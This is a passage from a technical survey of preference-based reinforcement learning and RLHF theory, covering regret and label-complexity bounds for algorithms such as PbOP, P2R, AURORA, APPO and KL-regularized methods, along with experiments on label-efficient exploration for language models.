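5. It runs both policies once and asks a person which trajectory is better.

Least squares can't be applied directly in the second step, because it predicts numbers and the dynamics produce states. Value-targeted regression, a method from standard reinforcement learning, solves this by choosing a function V that maps each state to a number between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, the label is V(s′). Each candidate model predicts the expected value of V at the next state. The noise in the label has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1, so the confidence set from least squares works as before, with the triple (s, a, V) as the input.

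In standard reinforcement learning, V is the learner's current estimate of the reward obtainable from each state, which focuses the fit on what affects reward. PbOP receives no rewards, so it has no such estimate. For each state and action, it uses the V for which the remaining models' predictions differ most. The size of that difference is the transition bonus.

For any two models, the disagreement is largest when V is 1 on the states to which the first model assigns a higher probability than the second, and 0 on all others. The regression then predicts whether the next state is one where V is 1. Suppose a delivery robot is about to enter one of two corridors. If the first model gives the left corridor a 70% chance and the second gives it 40%, then V is 1 for the left corridor and the transition bonus is 0.3. The transition bonus of a whole trajectory is the sum of the bonuses at each step.

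PbOP simulates policies in its fitted model to decide which ones to discard. For two policies π and π′, let B(π, π′) be the preference bonus plus both transition bonuses, averaged over simulated trajectories. PbOP keeps π if its predicted chance of beating π′ plus B(π, π′) is at least 1/2 for every other policy π′. It then runs the pair of remaining policies with the largest B.

### Why an episode's regret is at most its bonuses

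Suppose both confidence sets contain the truth. The proof first bounds the error from simulating trajectories with the fitted dynamics instead of the true ones. The bound applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on two trajectories, such as the probability that the first one wins. The proof replaces the true dynamics with the fitted ones one step at a time. Each replacement changes the average of some function of the next state with values between 0 and 1, so it changes the result by at most the transition bonus at that step. Over a whole episode, the simulation is therefore off by at most the sum of the transition bonuses of the two trajectories.

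The fitted comparison function adds an error of at most the preference bonus. With all the errors combined, the predicted chance that π beats π′ is within B(π, π′) of the true chance.

The best policy π*'s true probability of beating any opponent is at least 1/2. Its predicted probability plus B is therefore also at least 1/2 against every opponent, so PbOP never discards it.

Now let π be any other policy that PbOP keeps. Its predicted chance of beating π* is at least 1/2 − B(π*, π), so the predicted chance that π* beats π is at most 1/2 + B(π*, π). The true chance can be larger by another B(π*, π), which gives

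P(π* beats π) − 1/2 ≤ 2B(π*, π) ≤ 2B(π₁, π₂),

where π₁ and π₂ are the policies that the learner runs. The last step holds because π* and π were both available when the learner chose the pair with the largest B. Both π₁ and π₂ satisfy this inequality, so the regret of the episode is at most 4B(π₁, π₂). (The printed proof has 2 in place of 4, which doesn't affect the rate.)

This is the dueling-bandit argument about the widest pair of kept answers, with an allowance for errors in the simulation.

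### The regret bound

The total regret is now bounded by a sum of widths. Over n inputs, such a sum grows like the square root of the eluder dimension times β times n. K episodes supply K comparisons and 2HK transitions, so with high probability

Reg(K) ≤ Õ(√(d_P·H·K·log N_P) + √(d_T·K·log N_T)).

Here d_P and N_P are the eluder dimension and covering number of the function class that describes the dynamics, whose functions map (s, a, V) to the average of V over the next state. d_T and N_T are the same quantities for the class of comparison functions on pairs of trajectories. All four are measured at scale 1/K. The widths in the proof are averages over simulated trajectories, but replacing them with the widths on real trajectories introduces only a constant factor and smaller terms.

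Neither term contains the number of states or actions. The horizon appears only in the first term because each episode has H transitions per policy but only one label. Regret here counts lost wins, so each episode adds at most 1 to it, regardless of length.

If both classes are linear, the bound is of order d_P√(HK) + d_T√K, where d_P and d_T are now the numbers of features. With 10 features each and H = 100, this is 110√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. The dynamics term makes up ten elevenths of this bound, which is vacuous until about 12,000 episodes.

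With a logistic link, the bound on d_T also includes the squared slope ratio. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories of length H can differ by as much as H, so the slope ratio can grow exponentially with H.

The same method works for once-per-episode feedback. The learner fits a function to the verdicts on single trajectories and runs the remaining policy it is most uncertain about. Chen and colleagues prove the same bound for it, with the eluder dimension and covering number of the verdict function in the second term.

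### How much of the bound is necessary

A lower bound for linear classes comes from turning any comparison algorithm into one for once-per-episode feedback. The learner runs both policies that the comparison algorithm proposes and gets a thumbs up or down for each trajectory. If exactly one trajectory gets a thumbs up, the learner reports it as the preferred one. If they tie, it flips a coin. When the chances of a thumbs up are p and q, the first trajectory wins with probability

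p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q)/2.

The algorithm therefore receives ordinary comparisons with a linear link, and every lost win corresponds to two units of lost approval. So learning from comparisons can't be easier than learning from once-per-episode feedback, up to constant factors.

Once-per-episode feedback, in turn, is at least as hard as standard reinforcement learning, where the learner sees the reward of every step and still has worst-case regret of order d_P√K. It is also at least as hard as a linear bandit with trajectories as the options, where the worst-case regret is of order d_T√K. Chen and colleagues conclude that for every comparison algorithm there is a linear problem on which its regret is Ω((d_P + d_T)√K), meaning at least a constant times that amount.

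This matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors and a factor of √H in the dynamics term. They conjecture that the upper bound is the loose one, and that an analysis using the variance of the next state's value could remove the extra √H.

### Comparing more than two trajectories

A robotics lab may find it hard to run new trajectories but easy to compare the ones it has. Chen and colleagues extend PbOP to run n policies per episode and collect a preference label for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of trajectories. For a fixed total number of trajectories, this shrinks the comparison term of the regret bound by a factor of √n and leaves the dynamics term unchanged.

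The table shows what this means for 1,000 trajectories.

| Trajectories per episode | Episodes | Labels | Comparison term relative to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,500 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 125 | 3,500 | 0.50 |

The method saves trajectories but not labels. With groups of eight, it uses seven times as many labels to halve the average regret per trajectory. The same number of labels on separate pairs would divide that regret by 2.6 but require 7,000 trajectories. The theorem assumes that each pair is judged independently, so it doesn't cover a person who ranks all eight trajectories.

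### A search no computer can finish

PbOP's weakness is its third step, which compares every policy with every other. Because people can judge a trajectory as a whole, these policies include all those that depend on the history. Even with two states, two actions, ten steps and a fixed starting state, there are 349,525 possible histories at which the agent has to choose an action, and so 2^349,525 deterministic policies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient and leave open whether a more restricted setting would allow an algorithm that is efficient in both data and computation.

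### Learning values instead of dynamics

PbOP learns where each action leads, whether or not it matters for the reward. Model-free methods aim directly at the Q-function, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and acting optimally from then on. The true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[max over a′ of Q_{h+1}(s′, a′)],

where r_h is the reward at step h. If f is a candidate Q-function, its Bellman error at a state and action is the left side minus the right side, with f in place of Q. When the agent picks whatever action f rates highest, the amount by which f overestimates the agent's total reward equals the sum of the average Bellman errors along the way. So if f is at least as optimistic as the truth, these errors bound the regret.

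The Bellman eluder dimension measures how often such errors can be large on new data after being small on earlier data. Unlike the ordinary eluder dimension, it uses Bellman errors instead of rewards as the functions, and its inputs are the distributions of states and actions that policies produce. A new distribution is ε-dependent on earlier ones if every candidate whose squared average errors on the earlier ones sum to at most ε² also has an average error of at most ε on the new one. When Q-functions are linear in d features, the dimension is of order d up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states.

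Feng and Fu combine this dimension with posterior sampling. If the dynamics are known, a candidate Q-function implies a reward for each step, equal to its value at that step minus its expected best value at the next state. The link function converts the difference between two trajectories' total rewards into a probability of preference, so the learner can update a posterior over Q-functions using comparisons alone. In each episode, the learner draws one Q-function from the posterior, follows the corresponding policy, and compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous episode's policy. Reusing the previous policy at most doubles the regret, because each policy counts twice.

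Their bound on Bayesian regret is of order κH√(dK·log N), where d is the Bellman eluder dimension and N is a bracketing number. (They state that κ = 2 for the logistic link. In fact κ is at least 4, and it grows like e^H when the total reward can differ by H.)

The theorem has two limitations. First, the analysis treats the dynamics as known. Feng and Fu suggest estimating them from visit counts, but that limits the method to problems with few states. Second, d and N describe an enlarged class of functions, which must contain every average that the posterior could produce. A linear class stays linear when enlarged this way. For a finite class, Feng and Fu note that log N can grow in proportion to the number of episodes K, because K binary labels have 2^K possible outcomes. The regret bound is then no better than linear in K.

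### Step rewards that cancel

A low Bellman eluder dimension is enough for efficient learning when the learner sees the reward of each step, but *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that it isn't enough when the learner sees only the total. The paper gives examples with two steps, known dynamics and rewards that are generalized linear in d features. In these problems, a learner that sees per-step rewards can find an ε-optimal policy in about d²/ε² episodes, while one that sees only totals needs a number of episodes exponential in d even to get within 0.1 of the best policy.

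For example, let z be a linear score for the first action, between −1 and 1. The first step's reward is (1 + z)/4. The second step's reward is (1 − z)/4, plus z − 1/2 if z is above 1/2. The z/4 terms cancel, so the total reward is 1/2 for every action with a score of 1/2 or less. Above that score, the total rises to 1 for the best action.

Suppose the actions are the points on a unit sphere in 100 dimensions and z is the dot product of the action with an unknown unit vector. Only about one action in 20 million has z above 1/2. A learner that sees only total rewards gets the same result from every other action, so it learns almost nothing about the vector until it happens to try one of these rare actions. A learner that sees the first step's reward could work out the vector from 100 suitable actions, or somewhat more if the rewards are noisy.

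Comparisons don't make these problems easier. A learner that sees total rewards can use the coin-flip reduction to generate comparisons with a linear link, so an algorithm that solved these problems from such comparisons would also solve them from total rewards.

PbOP's bound is consistent with this result because d_T measures comparison functions on whole trajectories and must be exponential in d here. Feng and Fu's theorem is harder to reconcile with it. Their proof bounds the error in each step's values separately, but each label depends only on the totals, where errors at different steps can cancel. The theorem could still hold if enlarging the class makes its dimension exponential in these problems. Either way, a low Bellman eluder dimension for the original class can't be sufficient. For rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm that models the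 dynamics.

### Fitting values and rewards together

Chen, Jia and colleagues also give an algorithm that does learn efficiently from totals, under the different condition that coverability is small. Coverability is the smallest number C for which, at each step, one distribution over states and actions gives every state–action pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. If C is small, a modest amount of varied data is relevant to every policy. With M states and A actions, C is at most MA. C can be very large for text, where every partial answer is a separate state. If the class contained all policies, C would be the number of possible answers, so the condition helps only when the policies in the class tend to produce overlapping text.

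They show that fitting a reward function to the observed totals and then planning optimistically with it can fail however much data the learner collects, because an error in the fitted reward can keep the learner in regions where its data never correct the error. Their algorithm instead chooses a reward function and a Q-function together. It selects the pair with the highest predicted reward from the starting state, after subtracting penalties for failing to fit the observed totals and for violating the Bellman equation.

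The learner collects data by running one episode for each h from 1 to H, following the new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. Consecutive episodes therefore use policies that differ at only one step, which helps show what that step contributes. The algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy in about C·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d is now the log covering number of the function classes. The bound does not depend on the eluder dimension, so it can cover reward classes for which PbOP's guarantee is useless.

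This guarantee covers the final policy, not regret. In each group of H episodes, only one follows the new policy to the end, and the others may keep getting the reference policy's reward.

The problem is easier when the dynamics are deterministic, as they are when a language model writes an answer. The reward of each step is then exactly the value of the chosen action minus the value of the next state, so a Q-function determines the total reward of every trajectory. The learner no longer needs a separate class of reward functions, and it can follow its newest policy in every episode. If the number of episodes is known in advance, the guarantee amounts to a regret bound of order H²√(C·d·K), with C defined slightly differently.

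For comparisons, the method uses log loss instead of squared error on totals and compares each new trajectory with one from the reference policy. The number of episodes grows at the same rate as before, but the bound hides a constant that depends on the scale of the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. Because the reference policy never improves, these comparisons become uninformative when the new policy is much better.

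### A dimension for totals and comparisons

Mao and colleagues introduce the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension (DEED), a complexity measure meant for both features of the problem. Their algorithm, Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ), learns Q-functions from comparisons of trajectories.

They work out the bound for linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the dynamics are linear in d features of the state and action. DEED is then of order dH, which is natural because the total reward of a trajectory depends on d weights for each of H steps. The cancellation in the example above cannot occur when rewards are truly linear, because it depended on a kink at z = 1/2.

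After T rounds, the regret in this case is

Õ(dH√T·max(H^(3/2), κ)).

The paper writes 1/κ because it defines κ as the reciprocal of the constant used here. Whether κ or H^(3/2) is larger depends on how rewards are scaled. If the total rewards of two trajectories never differ by more than 1, κ is about 5.1 under the Bradley–Terry model, and H^(3/2) is larger from H = 3 onwards. If the rewards can differ by 1 at each step, κ is always larger. At H = 10, it is about 22,000, compared with 32 for H^(3/2).

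For linear problems with a moderate range of rewards, Mao and colleagues' bound supports their conclusion that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. But the conclusion can't hold for every class that is easy to learn from per-step rewards, given the exponential gap that Chen, Jia and colleagues found.

### Judges with hidden states

All these methods assume that a trajectory determines how likely a person is to prefer it, and they treat whatever happens in the person's mind as part of an unknown function. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) models that process explicitly. A reader of a long answer may become confused, amused or annoyed partway through, and this internal state affects how they rate the rest. The learner sees the text and the feedback, which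 may arrive at several points in an episode, but not the internal state.

Treating the entire history as the state would avoid modelling the internal states, but the number of histories grows exponentially with H, and so does the part of the regret bound that depends on the number of states. Kausik and colleagues model the internal states, which reduces this part to a polynomial in H and the numbers of states and actions. The reward function adds p√(d_E·d_C·T), where p is the number of steps with feedback, d_E is an eluder dimension and d_C plays the role of the log covering number.

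Their example of a combination lock shows why intermediate feedback can be valuable. The lock clicks at each dial if all the digits so far are correct. With four dials of ten digits, someone who hears every click can find the combination one digit at a time, in at most 40 attempts, while someone who learns only whether the lock opened may need 10,000.

Numerical feedback, such as a thumbs up for a single trajectory, is easier to analyse than comparisons, so it would be convenient to reuse an algorithm designed for it. A black-box reduction does this by giving the algorithm the result of each comparison as a numerical reward, without looking inside the algorithm. But regret counts both of the policies being compared. If the algorithm controls both and is rewarded when the first wins, it will learn to run the best policy against the worst. If the second policy is fixed, the first can improve,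 but the second adds the same regret in every episode. When regret averages the two policies, a fixed policy that is one unit of reward below the best adds K/2 to the regret over K episodes.

Kausik and colleagues prove that a naive black-box reduction fails to give regret that grows more slowly than K. Wang and colleagues use a fixed comparison trajectory, which doesn't conflict with this result because their guarantees apply only to the new policy. To make both policies good, Kausik and colleagues develop a white-box reduction, which changes the inner workings of the numerical algorithm. It converts regret bounds for a large class of optimistic algorithms into bounds for comparisons.

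## Counting human labels separately from episodes

A simulated robot can run a million episodes overnight, but a person may need a minute to compare two of them. PbOP and most of the other algorithms so far collect a label in every episode. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues point out in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF language model, on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, a tiny amount compared with the internet text used to train the base model. A learner can use fewer labels by skipping those it can already predict or by choosing pairs whose labels carry more information.

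### The Preference-to-Reward interface

Wang and colleagues place a Preference-to-Reward (P2R) interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs a number for every trajectory. The learner first runs a random policy once to get a baseline trajectory τ₀. Its confidence set starts out as the whole reward class. Each time the algorithm produces a trajectory τ, the interface works as follows:

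1. If τ already has a reward, reuse it.
2. Otherwise, compute the gap r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every r in the confidence set.
3. If these gaps all lie within 2ε₀ of each other, use any one of them as the reward.
4. If they don't, ask a person to compare τ with τ₀ m times. Convert the share of wins into a reward gap by inverting the link function, and use that gap as the reward.
5. After asking, drop every reward function whose squared errors on the measured gaps add up to more than ε₀²/4.

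The algorithm therefore receives rewards relative to the baseline, which doesn't change which policy is best.

The guarantee assumes realizability and a known link function whose slope is at least 1/κ at every possible gap. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace this global minimum.

The reinforcement learning algorithm must also tolerate errors in the rewards. It is g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy when every reward is off by up to g(ε), and the interface sets ε₀ = g(ε)/2. This tolerance is easy to get with finitely many states and actions, because errors of ε/(4H) per step change a policy's total reward by at most ε/4. A policy within ε/2 of the best under the wrong rewards is therefore within ε of the best under the true ones.

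### Why the questions run out

Let d be the eluder dimension at scale ε₀. Wang and colleagues choose m large enough that each measured gap is within ε₀/(4√d) of the truth. Over d measurements, the square root of the summed squared errors is then at most ε₀/4. By the same measure, every function in the confidence set is within ε₀/2 of the measured gaps, and so within 3ε₀/4 of the true function.

Suppose the learner needs a person to judge a new trajectory. Two functions in the set differ by more than 2ε₀ on that trajectory, so at least one of them differs from the true function by more than ε₀ there. But that function nearly agrees with the true one on everything measured so far, so the new trajectory is ε₀-independent of the earlier ones. A sequence in which each trajectory is ε₀-independent of those before it can't be longer than d, so people judge at most d different trajectories.

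The earlier count of wide inputs included a factor of β/ε² for noisy labels. Here m absorbs that cost. It is of order dκ²/ε₀² up to logarithms, which gives a total of

Õ(d²κ²/g(ε)²) labels.

The bound on human labels doesn't depend on the number of episodes. After measuring at most d trajectories, the learner can score a million others without human help, so training has to pause for human labels at most d times.

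The constants are still forbidding. With d = 10, reward gaps of at most 1, ε₀ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof asks for about 10 million comparisons per measured trajectory. (It also treats repeated labels of one pair as independent.)

The interface saves labels only if the reward class is simpler than the dynamics. In a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps per episode, and per-step rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy within 1 unit of the best takes about a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. If people compare single state–action pairs and every pair can have its own reward, the label bound is about 2.6 billion, far more than the number of episodes. If the rewards are instead linear in 10 features, the bound is about 260,000.

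The label bound can also depend on the number of episodes through the tolerance g(ε). Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm robust, but only to errors of 1/C, where C is the number of episodes it needs. Substituting this tolerance into the formula gives d²κ²C² labels, which grows with the square of the number of episodes. The label count is separate from the episode count only for algorithms that tolerate larger errors.

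The paper also gives an algorithm, P-OMLE, that learns directly from comparisons and uses one label per iteration. Its label bound grows linearly with d, compared with d³ when the interface runs on top of the corresponding reward-based algorithm. However, the number of labels P-OMLE needs depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn.

### The class widened by a constant

The d in these bounds is the eluder dimension of the class of functions r + c, where r is in the reward class and c is a constant between −H and 0, rather than that of the reward class itself. The learner has to fit c as well because comparisons with τ₀ reveal r(τ) − r(τ₀), and r(τ₀) is unknown.

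This barely matters for linear rewards, because the constant acts as the weight of one extra feature that always equals 1. The number of features rises from d to d + 1, so the dimension stays of order d up to logarithms.

For a general class, Wang and colleagues prove only that the widened class has eluder dimension at most

O(H·dim_E^1.5/ε),

where dim_E belongs to the original class at scale ε/2. Their proof sorts a long sequence of independent inputs into groups with nearly equal constants. Some group must be large, and within it the constant hardly varies, so the group is almost an independent sequence for the original class. With H = 10, dim_E = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3,200 even without its constant factor. Because the label count contains d², it can then grow like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε² when g(ε) is proportional to ε. Wang and colleagues give no example of a class that gets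 this much worse, so the bound may be loose.

### Asking only when the best action is in doubt

A learner that only has to choose good actions doesn't need to estimate every reward accurately. AURORA, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm for contextual dueling bandits, keeps a confidence set of functions and lists every action that at least one of them ranks best. If the list contains only one action, the learner plays it without requesting a human label. As long as the set contains the true function, that action is the best one and the round adds no regret.

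Suppose instead that the list contains the best action a* and another action b. As in the earlier rule for dueling bandits, the width at the pair (a*, b) is then at least the true advantage of a* over b. That advantage is at least Δ, the smallest one the best action has over any other in any context, and the eluder dimension limits how often the width can be that large. Sekhari and colleagues prove

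regret of order min{√T, d/Δ} and labels of order min{T, d²/Δ²},

leaving out logarithms and the number of actions. The learner doesn't need to know Δ.

Ji, He and Gu (2024) object in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* that AURORA's regret bound grows with the number of actions, which makes it too large to be useful when the actions are possible answers. Their algorithm, APPO, assumes linear rewards. APPO queries a human label for a pair of answers only if √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) exceeds a threshold Γ, where φ is the difference between the answers' feature vectors and V is the matrix from the linear eluder proof, built from the labelled pairs.

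The determinant argument then bounds the number of labels. Each label multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1 + Γ², so the learner can request only about d/Γ² labels, up to logarithmic factors. With Γ of order Δ/√d, the bound is about d²/Δ². For 10 features and Δ = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels, however long the learner runs.

APPO's regret bound is of order d²/Δ, but it covers only the first answer in each pair, because the algorithm draws the second at random. The learner must also know Δ to set the threshold. Δ is a minimum over all prompts, so one prompt with two almost equally good answers can make it tiny. At Δ = 0.001, the label bound is 100 million.

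### Trading regret for labels

Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, obtain a guarantee without a minimum gap, for episodes with unknown dynamics. Their first algorithm, PR-LSVI, assumes that both rewards and dynamics are linear in d features. In each episode it

1. fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and adds random noise, with more noise in directions that the labels have covered poorly;
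2. plans with the noisy weights and similarly noisy value estimates;
3. runs the resulting policy and the previous episode's policy once each;
4. draws many pairs of reward functions from the noise distribution and averages how much they disagree about the reward gap between the two trajectories;
5. asks a person only if this average exceeds ε.

Because the noise is normally distributed, the average in step 4 is a constant times √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), so the query rule is essentially APPO's. With finitely many actions and the Bradley–Terry model, every step takes polynomial time, whereas PbOP has to compare every pair of policies.

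With B the largest length of the weight vector and γ = √(κ + B²), Wu and Sun prove

regret = Õ(εT√d + √T·d³H^(5/2)γ + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³),

labels = Õ(d⁴γ⁴/ε²).

The first regret term is the price of leaving disagreements smaller than ε unresolved. Setting ε = T^(−b), with b at most 1/2, gives regret of order T^(1−b) and labels of order T^(2b). For a million episodes, ignoring all other factors:

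| b | Regret | Labels | Average regret per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 0.032 |

In every row, the average regret is one over the square root of the number of labels. Extra episodes without extra labels don't improve it. Sekhari and colleagues had already proved that this tradeoff between regret and labels is the best possible in the worst case. Any algorithm that guarantees regret of order T^(1−b) needs at least order T^(2b) labels on some problem. The gap Δ allows AURORA and APPO to do better on easier problems.

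The dependence on d and γ can probably be improved, as Wu and Sun acknowledge. Applying the determinant argument to their query rule gives order d²γ²/ε² labels. With 10 features, γ² = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels instead of 100 million.

For nonlinear classes, their second algorithm, PbTS, samples the reward function and the dynamics from a posterior and applies the same disagreement test. Its Bayesian regret is of order

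εT + H²d_P√(T·log N_P) + κd_R√(T·log N_R),

and its expected number of labels is of order

min{κd_R√(T·log N_R)/ε, κ²d₂·log N_R/ε²},

up to logarithms. N_P and N_R are bracketing numbers for the dynamics and the rewards. d_P and d_R are versions of the eluder dimension that add up absolute differences instead of squares, and d₂ is the ordinary version for rewards. The reward quantities describe the class of reward gaps between two trajectories, where any unknown constant cancels.

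### Finding one good policy

Regret during training matters less if nobody uses the agent until training ends. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. They measure simple regret, which is how far the learner's final policy falls short of the optimal one.

The algorithm PSPL starts with a fixed set of old comparisons and uses them to form a posterior over rewards and dynamics. In each online episode, it draws two complete models from the posterior, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies, and asks a person which trajectory is better. The final policy is the best one under the most probable model. With S states and A actions, the simple regret after K episodes is of order √(S²AH³/K), up to logarithms. PSPL asks for a label in every episode, so it can reduce the number of labels only through the old comparisons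 or a better choice of trajectory pairs.

The model of the rater has two parameters: how consistently they follow their own scores and how well they know the true reward. The old comparisons are more useful when both are higher. But in the theorem as printed, regret falls exponentially with the number of old comparisons, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of states and actions. This can't hold for arbitrary data, since 100 comparisons of two actions each cover at most 200 of 1,000 unrelated actions.

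Exact posteriors are hard to compute, so the practical version of PSPL refits the model after randomly dropping some comparisons and perturbing the prior, then treats each fit as a posterior draw. On two small control benchmarks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, it had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling and the algorithm from *Dueling RL*. The comparison with *Dueling RL* is uneven because its algorithm, unlike the other two, did not receive the old data.

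### Label savings on language models

Researchers were choosing queries by uncertainty before these theorems were proved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the common rule of picking queries on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Van Roy, who introduced the eluder dimension with Russo, has since tested such rules on language models with colleagues at Google DeepMind.

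In the earlier study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate answers, and an exploration rule selected two to compare. The reward model was an ensemble of 10 small networks that took Nano's internal representation of each answer as input. A separate reward model, based on the much larger Gemini Pro, simulated the human's choices using Bradley–Terry probabilities.

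They compared four rules:

| Rule | How it picks two answers |
|---|---|
| Passive | At random |
| Boltzmann | At random, favouring high estimated reward |
| Infomax | The pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favourites of two randomly drawn ensemble members |

For each of 2,048 new prompts, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 answers. Performance was measured by how often the simulated human preferred that pick to an ordinary Nano answer. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the performance of 30,000 passively collected labels with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann, the best rule without uncertainty estimates, lagged well behind.

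Infomax did very well early on but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. The theory of dueling bandits suggests this happened because Infomax picks the most uncertain pair from all answers, so it can use labels to estimate how bad a poor answer is. MaxInP also picks the most uncertain pair, but only among answers that might be best.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also trained the language model. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 200,000 training prompts and a simulated human based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. After every batch of 64 prompts, the learner updated both the reward model and the language model. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt and requested a comparison of the pair whose predicted preference varied most across an ensemble of 100 networks. This is infomax again, but the candidates come from a model that keeps improving,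 so fewer labels may be wasted on poor answers.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the uncertainty-guided learner matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction in labels comes from updating during training rather than from choosing informative pairs, because the offline method collected every comparison from the initial model. An online learner that compared random pairs also beat the offline method, though not by as much as the uncertainty-guided learner.

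Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. They fit a curve to each method's win rates and extend the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times beyond its data. Unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured, the thousandfold saving depends on both curves keeping their shape.

Both studies request a label for every prompt, so these savings come from choosing which pair to label. Ji and colleagues tested skipping some label requests altogether. Their practical method, ADPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the model is confident about a pair, ADPO uses the model's own prediction as the label. On a dataset of 62,000 comparisons, ADPO used about half the labels and scored 0.35 percentage points higher than DPO on a set of standard benchmarks. The answers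 in the dataset were fixed, so the experiment measured label savings but did not test exploration.

Diversity is another criterion. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024) selects a spread-out subset of the model's own answers for expert labelling, then trains a reward model on those labels.

### What stands in for the confidence set

P2R and AURORA directly use the confidence sets from the theory, but searching such a set is hard when the model is as large as a language model. Most practical methods replace it with something that requires less computation.

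| Method | What the learner computes | Relation to a confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| P2R, AURORA | Disagreement within an explicit set | The set itself |
| APPO | √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) | Width of an ellipsoidal set, for linear rewards |
| PR-LSVI | Average disagreement between random draws | The same width, up to a constant |
| PbTS | Disagreement between posterior draws | The set appears only in the proof |
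| Ensembles in the DeepMind studies | Spread of 10 or 100 networks | No guarantee that the truth lies within the spread |
| ADPO | The language model's own confidence | None |

The ensembles come closest to the theory among the methods tested on language models. Double Thompson sampling resembles FGTS.CDB, which compares the best answers under two posterior draws, but it lacks the feel-good term and an exact posterior. The ensemble members start from different random weights and are trained on the same labels, so they tend to disagree where labels are scarce. But they share one internal representation of the text. If it misses a feature people care about, all the members can agree on a wrong reward, and neither rule will target comparisons that could reveal the error.

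Dwaracherla and colleagues checked their uncertainty estimates. The ensemble predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model, but it was much better at predicting pairs of labels jointly, which requires some information about which errors tend to occur together. This is good evidence that disagreement within the ensemble is informative on average. The regret proofs require a stronger condition, that a set contains the true reward function in every round, including on answers unlike any that people have judged.

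## Faster rates when the policy is kept close to a reference policy

Developers of language models usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before RLHF. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that RLHF can erode abilities the model already had, and that the penalty limits this damage. The penalty also allows regret to grow like log T instead of √T, if regret counts the penalty as well as the reward.

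### The penalised objective

The value of a policy π is now

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref),

where x is a prompt and a is the answer that π gives. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over prompts and π's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that the reference rarely gives. A small η means a strong penalty.

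The best policy reweights the reference exponentially:

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(η·r(x, a))/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives two answers equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy then gives the better answer 73% of the time at η = 1 and 99.3% of the time at η = 5.

Solving this formula for r and substituting it into J gives

J(π) = (1/η)·E[log Z(x)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π*).

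Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π*. Any other policy therefore falls short by KL(π‖π*)/η.

### Why small reward errors cost so little

Suppose the learner acts on an estimate R whose error is e = R − r. For s between 0 and 1, let π_s be the best policy for the reward r + s·e. As s rises, π_s moves from π* to the learner's policy π_R. For a single prompt, the function A(s) = log E[exp(ηs·e)], with answers drawn from π*, has second derivative η²·Var_s(e), where Var_s is the variance over answers from π_s. The divergence KL(π_R‖π*) equals A′(1) − A(1), and integrating by parts gives

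shortfall = η·∫₀¹ s·Var_s(e) ds.

This loss is at most η/2 times the largest variance along the path, so it is on the order of the squared reward error. In the example with rewards 1 and 0 and η = 1, a learner that overestimates the gap by 0.2 loses 0.0037. Halving the overestimate to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.00095, about a quarter as much.

Without the penalty, an error of 0.1 in estimating a reward can reduce the reward obtained by almost 0.1. If the true rewards of two answers differ by slightly less than 0.1, the error can reverse their order, and the learner then always picks the worse answer. With the penalty, the policy gives nearly tied answers similar probabilities regardless of which it ranks first (unless η is very large), so a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly.

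The variance also equals half the mean squared error in the reward gap between two answers drawn independently from π_s. The loss therefore depends only on gaps, which comparisons can measure.

### Logarithmic regret from optimism

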